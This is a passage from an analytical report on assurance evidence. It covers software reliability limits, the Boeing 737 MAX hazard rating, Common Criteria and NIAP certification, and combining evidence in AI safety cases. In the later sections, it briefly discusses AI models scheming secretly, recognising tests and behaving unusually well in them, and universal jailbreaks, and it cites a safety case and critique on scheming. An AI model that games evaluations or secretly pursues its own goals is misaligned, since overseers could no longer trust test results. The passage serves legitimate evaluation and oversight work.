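An alternative to a list of techniques is to run the software and count the failures. The rule of three, which limits what a clean red-team result can show, also applies to hours of operation. If software fails at a constant rate and runs for *t* hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*t*. A bound of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years on one unit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would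 need 1,000 years, and a software update could restart the count.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion 10-hour flights. Software that just met this target would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

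Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would show up so rarely that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

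Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could run the equivalent number of inputs in about 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence an observer should gain from a clean run. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, then:

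P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 99% chance that the software will complete a 10-hour flight without failing, but only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who already had good reason to trust the software would need less testing, but most of the confidence would then come from that earlier reason.

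A developer's record is unlikely to provide a strong enough reason. On similar assumptions, if a method has produced ultra-reliable software in all ten of its previous uses, its chance of succeeding next time is 11/12, or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that the new software falls short.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so developers can now simulate far more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this helps. But the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. AI developers who use one model to grade millions of another model's answers have the same problem.

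### Whether good practice shows a low failure rate

Since nobody can measure the failure rate, certification relies mostly on evidence that developers worked carefully. Critics object that this is evidence of effort. Rushby's slides, *Scientific Certification*, sum up the attitude as "we'll show how hard we've tried", with developers trying harder for more critical components. Rushby found little evidence about which practices work, or that doing more of them works better. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability could be inferred when developers had followed the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL).

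*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. Some engineers conclude that certifying software without a failure rate has always been right. Others agree that numbers are useless for design mistakes but want better practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can tell which practices are better without estimating which would lead to fewer accidents.

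Engineers who defend the current approach can point to its record. When Rushby wrote in 2011, no investigation had blamed software for the crash of a passenger aircraft. But there had been one accident with serious injuries, and several lesser incidents, after far less than a billion hours of flying. Rushby estimated that recent software might be failing about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also thought the record might not be due only to DO-178B, the previous version of the guidance, because aircraft designs change slowly, investigators study every accident, and the few companies that make aircraft systems have long experience.

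A more theoretical reply is that careful work makes it more likely that software has no dangerous faults at all. Software with no such faults never has a safety failure, however long it runs, so:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

Evidence about the process affects the first term on the right, and testing affects the second. In Rushby's example, nuclear regulators assume shutdown software is imperfect and typically want tests to show it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the regulators accepted that good practice left only a 10% chance of a fault, they could reach the same overall figure with about 300 trials.

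This is a good answer to the claim that process evidence is irrelevant, but someone still has to justify the 10%. Working backwards from his estimate of actual failures, Rushby suggests that the highest level of the older guidance may leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection. That is excellent, but far from one in a billion. Better estimates would need records of how often certified software, or software with a formal proof, later turned out to be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry has missed 20 years of opportunities to collect such records.

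### How Boeing graded the 737 MAX

All of this evidence depends on correct hazard classification. Holloway and Graydon warn that if developers assign software to Level D when its failure could be catastrophic, they are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them. The best-known example of a mistaken hazard classification is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

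The MAX had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic, according to a congressional investigation. Indonesian investigators found that the "major" rating exempted Boeing from a more rigorous analysis of how MCAS could fail. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design, since the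 rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

In 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, but did not change the system's hazard rating. Boeing's assessment also did not fully consider repeated activations, or the confusing alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Rushby had defended such delegation in 2011, partly because it provides more people to do the checking. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees who responded reported undue pressure. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA engineers did not know about the change to MCAS. A review by ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded that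 the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

Better software testing would probably not have helped, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. Holloway and Graydon explain that DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements, while a separate safety process covers whether those requirements are right. Rushby found in 2011 that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements, not programming errors.

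Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and never overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with new training for pilots. A law passed that December requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also requires the FAA to review assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the approval of critical design features. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that authority in September 2025.

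These changes are relevant to AI because frontier developers often rate the risk of their own models. A developer that rates the risk too low has to collect less evidence, and the missing evidence might have shown that the rating was wrong. A regulator with few staff would therefore do better to check the rating than every test that follows from it.

### Adapting the levels to machine learning

DO-178C assumes that developers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, and usually no particular number implements a particular requirement. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, also becomes nearly meaningless, because a network's code does much the same arithmetic for every input and a single test image may run almost every statement.

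*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that machine learning can satisfy the limited set of objectives that apply at Level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts Level C with a neural network that recognises the signs beside a runway. The paper treats the trained network as the detailed design that Level C requires, and uses peer review of the network to meet the objective that the design conforms to standards.

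For a trained model that recognizes signs in images from an aircraft's camera, evidence that follows the wording of DO-178C is weaker than the same objective would provide for ordinary software. A reviewer can read a conventional design to see whether it handles a dirty or damaged sign, but can't tell this from a model's million trained parameters, so the developer has to rely on tests with pictures of signs. Those tests can support only a modest claim about the failure rate, and only if the pictures resemble what the aircraft's camera will capture.

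EASA has therefore proposed additional evidence, which it calls "learning assurance". Under its guidance, last expanded in March 2024, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represents those conditions, and estimate how well the system will do on data it hasn't seen. EASA also grades AI systems by their autonomy. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work in a team with them, and Level 3 systems act largely on their own. A system that only advises the pilot could therefore have a low AI level but a high software level if its bad advice could be catastrophic.

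In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI and asked for comments by February 2026. The proposal was general, and a second was planned to apply it to particular areas of aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, were still drafting a joint process standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. Its first version concentrates on systems that finish learning before they enter service, which are much easier to certify because the system that flies is the same one the developer tested.

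In industry, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can identify other methods that give enough assurance. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report also grades how closely the AI is involved in safety, from making safety decisions itself to having no influence on them. It contains guidance rather than requirements. A committee has been working on a more detailed successor, TS 22440.

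Developers can also avoid some of these difficulties by adding a simple conventional program that blocks unsafe outputs. For example, a neural network could choose an aircraft's route while a small monitor rejects any route that passes too close to the ground. Rushby argues that a monitor can improve reliability a great deal because it can be simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect. The developer then needs the strongest evidence only for the monitor, provided that it catches every dangerous output and doesn't cause danger by rejecting good ones. A program can realistically check a route's height against a map, but checking a chatbot's medical advice is much harder.

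## IT security certification

Aviation regulators mainly worry about accidents, but certifiers of secure IT products must also consider attackers. Their main international standard, the Common Criteria, is the closest precedent for a single scale of AI assurance because its seven levels range from functional tests to formal proof. In July 2025, 35 countries belonged to the arrangement for recognising each other's certificates, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Management Advisory* (DoD OIG, 2025).

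### Targets and profiles

A vendor that wants a certificate first defines the "target of evaluation", which is the product or part of a product that evaluators will examine. The target could be a whole operating system or just the part that handles passwords.

A "security target" is a document that lists a product's security requirements, usually with the threats the product should resist and assumptions about how customers will use it. In this report's terms, it is the assurance claim. The vendor writes it, often with help from the private laboratory it has chosen as evaluator. The laboratory then checks the product against this document, and in the American scheme a government body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

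A "protection profile" is a standard set of requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Governments or user groups write these profiles without a particular vendor's product in mind. If two vendors base their security targets on the same profile, buyers can compare their products much more easily.

### Seven levels of evaluation

The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, is a grade for the evaluation. Common Criteria (2022), the text of the standard, defines seven levels:

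| Level | Main evidence added | How evaluators look for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests of whether the product works as documented | Search public sources and run tests |
| EAL2 | A basic design and the developer's own tests, some of which evaluators confirm | Analyse the design, assuming an attacker with basic ability |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests and controls against tampering during development | As at EAL2 |
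| EAL4 | A more detailed design and source code, part of which evaluators examine | Assume "enhanced-basic" ability |
| EAL5 | A design in semi-formal notation and a more orderly structure | Assume moderate ability |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies and a simple, layered design | Assume high ability |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and high-level design, with evidence that they match; evaluators confirm all the developer's tests | As at EAL6 |

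Each evaluation assurance level (EAL) includes everything in the level below, or a stricter version of it, so the order is hard to dispute. EAL7 ranks above EAL4 because it adds formal methods to testing and simulated attacks. This ranking doesn't imply that a proof is always better than a test. The order holds only for products with the same security target, because an EAL4 evaluation of one claim and an EAL2 evaluation of another are evidence about different things.

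Even EAL7, the highest level, requires a formal design of only the high-level structure. The proof for seL4, the verified operating-system core, goes further and extends to its code. According to the standard, EAL7 is currently practical only for products with tightly focused security functions, and EAL4 is the highest level that vendors are likely to find economical for an existing product line. In early 2009 the United States also recognised foreign certificates only up to EAL4, according to NIAP, the American certification body, so most commercial vendors had little reason to aim higher.

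A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means that the vendor has added at least one requirement to the level. The addition might be a much harder search for weaknesses, or just a procedure for fixing reported flaws, which none of the seven levels includes. The plus sign doesn't show which requirement was added. A reader's comment on TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes the company Secure Computing describing its EAL4+ certificate as "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings", which may have been true, depending on what the company had added.

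### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluators used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, whose requirements include authorising users and keeping audit records.

The weakness was in the profile's assumptions. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quotes the profile as being for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual attempts to breach security, not from determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. TaoSecurity adds that the profile applied to a networked system only if the entire network was under the same management, which rules out the internet.

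The certificate could therefore be accurate even if Windows 2000 was easy to attack over the internet. Evaluators had checked fairly thoroughly whether it met the profile, but a company that wanted to use it for a public web server needed evidence that it could resist internet attacks. For that claim, the certificate's likelihood ratio was probably close to 1.

Shapiro, a security researcher who was developing a rival operating system, exaggerated when he wrote that evaluators inspect essentially no code at EAL4, since the level requires them to examine some of it. He conceded that Microsoft had used the most complete operating-system profile available and that commercial Unix systems were no better.

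Microsoft exaggerated in the other direction when two later versions of Windows reached EAL4. Its *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4* described this as "a measure of how secure" they were. The level measures how thoroughly evaluators checked the product against its security target. If the target requires little, even a very thorough evaluation can't show that the product is secure.

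Comparing products by EAL number alone is more likely to mislead when a certificate covers only a small part of a product. Suppose a company is choosing software that lets staff connect from home. One product has an EAL4 certificate covering only how administrators log in. Another has an EAL2 certificate covering the encrypted connection, staff logins and software updates. The second certificate provides much more evidence about what the company is buying, despite its lower level.

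The official descriptions of the levels may not have helped. Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation" in a mailing-list discussion, *Windows 2000 declared secure*. He thought the Common Criteria community modestly overstated what the levels achieved because it worried that people would think assurance was impossibly difficult.

### The American move to protection profiles

Microsoft had at least used a published profile. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, pointed out that profiles were optional and less widely used than their supporters had probably expected, partly because they took so much work to write. A vendor that did not use one could choose its own requirements.

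Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*, a blog post by a technology vendor, reports that companies typically defined a narrow target to speed up the evaluation, then advertised the evaluation assurance level (EAL) without mentioning the scope. NIAP, which the National Security Agency runs, began moving from levels to protection profiles in October 2009. In 2013, it stopped accepting evaluations based on levels, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. Other countries can still use the levels, and all seven remain in iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026), a recent edition of the standard.

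An American certificate now shows that a product meets a particular profile. Under a rule called "exact conformance", the vendor must follow the profile exactly. The vendor can't leave out a mandatory requirement, and evaluators can't go beyond the profile's scope. Profiles also come with tests for individual security functions. For example, a profile might require evaluators to try connecting with an expired security certificate. Under a general level, evaluators choose more of the tests themselves.

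Evaluating products against a standard profile made results easier to compare and repeat, and gave vendors less room to exclude a weakness from the evaluation. But a vendor can't get credit for exceeding the profile's requirements, and a new type of product may have to wait for a profile. Evaluations also tend to be less thorough. The profile for network devices, for instance, takes most of its general requirements from EAL1, so evaluators don't have to read source code.

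*NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, argues that evaluations against these profiles are different but not less secure. The claim is plausible for well-known mistakes, because a precise test of encryption can reveal more than a general review of design documents. It is less convincing for mistakes that a profile's writers didn't foresee.

### How Ivanti's VPN got its certificate

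Vendors could still choose which profile to follow. Ivanti sold Connect Secure as a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach an office network through an encrypted connection. But DoD OIG found that Ivanti had it tested against the profile for network devices, not the one for VPNs. The certificate therefore didn't cover the product's main function. This was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPNs on NIAP's list had been tested against a VPN profile.

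The evidence was also out of date by the time NIAP relied on it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known vulnerabilities |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious vulnerabilities |
| 6 February 2024 | The laboratory searches again and does limited retesting with Ivanti's patches |
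| 8 February 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth vulnerability |
| 23 February 2024 | NIAP certifies the product |

NIAP officials told the inspector general that they hadn't known about the fifth vulnerability. Auditors notified them in May 2024, but the product was still on the approved list in July 2025. Buyers of systems for highly sensitive national security information rely on that list, and it didn't clearly show which features evaluators had tested.

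NIAP has since changed several rules. Vendors must now choose a profile that covers the product's core function. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* quotes NIAP's definition of that function as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". This definition is a good test because it ties the claim to what the vendor tells customers. NIAP also agreed to search for new vulnerabilities before certifying a product and to list the product's tested and untested features.

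### The EU's three levels

The EU kept general levels but has only three. Its Cybersecurity Act, in the texts on EUR-Lex and in Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework*, lets certification schemes use these levels for IT products and services:

| Level | Threats considered | Minimum evaluation | Who can vouch for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of technical documents | The manufacturer, if the scheme allows it, or an assessment body |
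| Substantial | Known risks and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities; tests that security functions work | An assessment body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The checks for "substantial", to a higher standard, plus penetration testing, in which testers try to break in | A national authority, or an assessment body with its approval or delegated power |

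If one of these evaluations isn't appropriate, assessors must substitute something with equivalent effect. Some schemes let only public bodies issue certificates.

Manufacturers may assess themselves only at the "basic" assurance level, and only for low-risk products. They must take responsibility for the product's compliance and give their technical documents to the national authority. The EU AI Act, by contrast, allows self-assessment for most high-risk uses. This difference is hard to justify by potential harm, although the shortage of qualified AI assessors may partly explain it.

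According to a copy on Glama, the EU's own Common Criteria scheme issues certificates only at "substantial" or "high", so a manufacturer can't use it to assess itself. The level depends on how thoroughly evaluators looked for vulnerabilities. An ordinary EAL4 evaluation qualifies for "high", even though evaluators assume an attacker only one step above the lowest ability level in the Common Criteria. A buyer could easily expect more from a certificate marked "high". A scale with fewer levels is simpler but hides differences between products at the same level.

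Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (copy by Springlex, 2024) lets makers of some important digital products show compliance with a certificate at level "substantial" or higher, if a suitable scheme exists. A grade that started as information for buyers can therefore become a way to meet a legal requirement, which gives vendors more reason to look for the easiest way to get that grade.

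The European Commission proposed a replacement law on 20 January 2026. The proposal, published by the Council of the EU, would keep the three levels and the limit on self-assessment, and let organisations certify their overall security. Governments generally welcomed the certification changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026). They disagree more about plans to restrict high-risk suppliers, and Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that several also question the proposal's legal basis. The current Act still applies because the European Parliament has not yet voted on the proposal. Tar and Newman (2026) describe a provisional timetable, with a committee vote in January 2027 and a vote of the full Parliament in March.

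### Who writes the claim for an AI system

An AI developer could exploit a general scale in the same way as a vendor with a narrow security target. The developer might claim that its model refuses 200 listed requests for help with biological weapons, in English, from users who don't try to get around its safeguards. Auditors could spend months testing this claim, with full access to the model's weights, and justifiably give their work the highest grade. Yet their work would provide almost no evidence about how the model responds to a determined attacker.

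Who writes the claim therefore matters as much as the grade. A regulator could write the equivalent of a protection profile for a particular use, such as AI agents that can change a company's software. The profile would state which actions the safeguards must prevent, how capable the assumed attacker is, and which tools and versions the evaluation must cover. Developers should help write it but shouldn't have the final say over what to leave out.

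The regulator would also need to avoid the disadvantages of exact conformance. It could make the profile a minimum, let developers add claims, and grade each claim separately. A developer that had tested its agent against much stronger attackers could then get credit for that work, but couldn't use it to hide a weak result on a required claim.

Profiles take time to write, and a general-purpose model can acquire new uses before a regulator finishes one. Until a suitable profile exists, a regulator could require developers to publish the exact claim beside every grade. Shapiro recommended something similar for Windows 2000, writing its result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's abbreviation before the grade. Most buyers would still have to look up the profile, but they would know that the number alone wasn't enough.

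## Combining different kinds of evidence about one system

Even a precisely written claim usually needs several kinds of evidence. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a deployed AI assistant will not give material help with making a pathogen. It could define "material help" as help that makes a non-expert much more likely to succeed than someone who has only the internet. The claim then depends on at least five things:

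- The model that testers examined is the one the public is using.
- The safeguard, here a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers, is switched on.
- The safeguard resists capable people who try to get around it.
- Staff follow the release procedure, so nobody puts out an untested version.
- The company would notice if the safeguard failed.

### The best evidence for each part

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of evidence could support each part if competent people produced it.

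| Part of the claim | Self-attestation | Third-party audit | Red-team result | Formal verification | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the deployed one | Weak | Medium: auditors check deployment records | Weak: two models can give similar answers | None | Strong, if the developer can't tamper with the chips |
| The safeguard is on | Weak | Medium: auditors inspect the settings | Medium: the live service blocks test requests | Strong: no answer can bypass the filter | Medium: the server loaded the filter |
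| It resists capable misusers | Weak | Weak, unless auditors run attacks | Strong | None | None |
| Staff follow the release procedure | Weak | Strong: auditors compare records with interviews | Weak | None | Weak: it shows what staff released, not how |
| The company would notice failures | Weak | Medium: auditors check logs and staffing | Strong, if staff don't know about the attacks in advance | Weak: every request reaches the log | Weak: the server loaded the monitoring software |

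No kind of evidence is strongest in every row, so a single ranking can't work even for this one claim. A regulator that always ranked proof first would give great weight to a proof that every answer passes through the filter, even if the filter lets through most dangerous answers. Always ranking red-teaming first could lead it to accept excellent tests of a model that the company never deployed.

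Audits would probably have the highest average score across the rows, since they provide some support for every part. But a company with five excellent audits and no red team would have almost no evidence about whether the filter resists attack, which is probably the part most likely to fail.

The table does support a narrower ranking, in which self-attestation is never stronger than an audit. An outsider who does the same check has less reason to report a false result. This ranking compares only the people vouching for a result, and it holds only when they have done similar work.

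The kinds of evidence also depend on each other. For instance, the proof about the filter needs hardware attestation or something similar to show that the public service runs the proved code.

### How a safety case holds the parts together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the pathogen example, the five parts would be claims in the argument, each with its evidence attached.

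*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that Britain adopted safety cases after a government committee in the 1970s found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often soon out of date. Safety cases required operators to assess their own risks and explain why their precautions were adequate. Industries such as offshore oil and railways later adopted them.

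*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for a hypothetical assistant much like the one in the pathogen example. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team records how long it takes to get each one answered. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long and how much harm would follow. The top-level claim is that expected harm stays below a threshold, which is easier to defend than a claim that the assistant will never help anyone cause harm.

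That conclusion rests on several smaller claims, including that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the deployed ones, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and that the red team is more competent on average than the attackers. The attackers in this example are novices with less than $30,000. A claim about capable misusers would need a much better red team, and no company could easily hire one that matched a government weapons programme.

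Clymer and colleagues also include a separate claim that the assistant can't pose the same kind of risk in any other way. The pathogen claim needs a similar addition, because all five of its parts could be true even if a thief runs a stolen copy of the model without the filter. Someone reviewing the argument might notice this gap, which a table of evidence wouldn't show.

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because it lacked the stealth of the most skilled humans. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) replied in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If that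 objection is right, better tests of stealth wouldn't close the gap in the argument.

Safety cases can become one-off documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI alignment for rarely treating the safety case as a way to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A developer that writes its case the week before release is mostly explaining decisions it has already made.

### Independent and repeated evidence

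In the invented example from the first section, a regulator starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a developer complies with a rule. The developer's signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.19 and a passed audit has a ratio of 3. If the two are independent given the truth, the regulator can multiply them:

4 × 1.19 × 3 ≈ 14.3

The odds rise to about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. "Independent given the truth" means that, among both compliant and non-compliant firms, those that sign are no more likely to pass the audit than those that don't.

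If the auditor only repeats the signed statement, every firm that signs also passes the audit. The audit then adds no evidence beyond the statement, and the odds stay at 4.75 to 1 (83%).

Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose 80 of every 100 non-compliant firms sign, 30 pass the audit, and all 30 that pass also sign. This is plausible, since a firm willing to fool an auditor would hardly hesitate to sign a form. If signing and passing are still independent among compliant firms, 85.5% of them do both, compared with 30% of non-compliant firms. The combined ratio is 2.85 and the odds are 11.4 to 1, slightly lower than the 12 to 1 from the audit alone. The signature no longer helps because every non-compliant firm that passes has signed, while a few compliant firms that pass have not.

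The general rule is to ask how much the second piece of evidence, B, adds once the first, A, is known:

odds after A and B = odds before × [P(A | true) ÷ P(A | false)] × [P(B | A, true) ÷ P(B | A, false)]

AI makes it cheap to produce evidence that only looks independent. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, warns that if one model writes a skill, works out its specification, generates the examples and judges them, every favourable result may share the same misunderstanding of the goal. It quotes a familiar formula for the number of independent results that *n* correlated ones are worth, where *ρ* is the correlation between each pair:

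*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, ten of them are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth only two. These figures are only illustrative, because regulators seldom know the correlation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites decades of research showing that experts who rely on the same source add little to each other's reports.

In the pathogen example, three red teams that use the same list of requests would all miss a danger that isn't on it. Even with different lists, all three could be wrong if the model recognises tests and behaves unusually well in them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same problem for research papers about whether a model is scheming. A regulator should therefore ask what single mistake could have produced all the good results.

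### Rules for adding up confidence

The right rule for combining evidence depends on how the pieces relate to each other. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes "alternative" arguments, which each support the claim independently, from "complementary" arguments, which each cover only part of it. The arguments for the five parts of the pathogen claim are complementary. A second red team would provide an alternative argument for one of those parts.

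Suppose a regulator is 99% confident that the tested model is the deployed one, 98% that the filter is on, 80% that it resists misusers, 95% that staff follow the procedure and 90% that the company would notice failures. Its confidence that all five are true can't exceed 80%, the figure for the weakest part. If the parts are independent, it is about 66%, and in the worst case it is 62%. (The assistant might still be harmless if one part were false, so these figures measure confidence in the argument.)

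A weakest-link rule, which grades the whole case by its weakest part, would give 80%. This is too high, but the rule is right to direct effort to the weakest part. Raising the figure for hardware attestation from 99% to 99.9% would increase the overall 66% by less than one percentage point, while raising the figure for red-teaming from 80% to 90% would increase it by about eight.

Confidence in a long argument requires very high confidence in each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found that 95% confidence in a small, seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks required 99.3% confidence in each component.

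Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, compare several calculations on the same three subclaims, in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary; worst case | Add the doubts and subtract from 100% | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
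| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply, using the confidence in each given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| All address the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| All support the same claim, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

A developer free to choose the calculation could report anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the regulator should decide how the parts relate before anyone fills in the numbers.

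When the dependence is more complicated, engineers can use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which facts affect which others, with a probability for each link. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built one for software that had passed both statistical tests and formal verification. Both kinds of evidence could mislead if the specification was wrong. In one example, either kind alone left 12% doubt about the claim, and together they left 4.5%, compared with the 1.4% that multiplying the doubts would have given.

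In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence in the software was 99.96% after 10,006 tests without a failure, but fell to 96.7% after the software also passed verification. They had cautiously assumed that software would always pass verification against a faulty specification, so a pass made a faulty specification more likely. They doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs in this example, but the effect isn't absurd. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so if a red team reports 10,000 failed attacks, the program grading the answers might be faulty, and the regulator should check it.

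### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that nine of them could give implausible results. One method based confidence that a system was safe partly on confidence that engineers had listed all its hazards. Reducing confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

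Another method let good evidence hide bad evidence. In an argument about 21 hazards, very poor evidence about one of them lowered the overall score only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because assessors first check the logic and judge whether each subclaim is true, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. A hazard list with 0.1% confidence would stop the process. This answers the extreme examples well, but it makes the method depend mostly on the earlier judgement.

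Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about the problem that average confidence depends on how an argument is divided. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, since the parts of an argument usually divide naturally. But an AI developer has a reason to divide its argument this way. It could list "the filter is on" separately for each of 50 data centres so that its one weak red-team result barely lowers the average.

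Graydon and Holloway complained more broadly that nobody had shown that these methods work in practice. One team had tested its method on 31 master's students, apparently using the same data to set the method up and to check it. Comparing calculated confidence with later accidents would provide better evidence, but accidents are rare and safety cases are often confidential. Newer proposals leave similar problems open. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a ceiling on the confidence that a clean test can support, but does not work out how to combine ceilings from different kinds of evidence.

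### Judgement with recorded doubts

Assurance 2.0, the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in their 2020 manifesto, relies mainly on reasoning, with numbers as a supplement. Assessors search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they dealt with each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, from an undercutting one, which is a reason to doubt the support for it. For example, a successful attack on the filter rebuts the claim that it resists attack, while the discovery that a red team's grading program was broken undercuts the team's clean result.

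Assessors can accept some doubts if they justify doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, for example, that ten minor warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when 100 would not be. Assessors have to resolve any doubt that could matter by itself.

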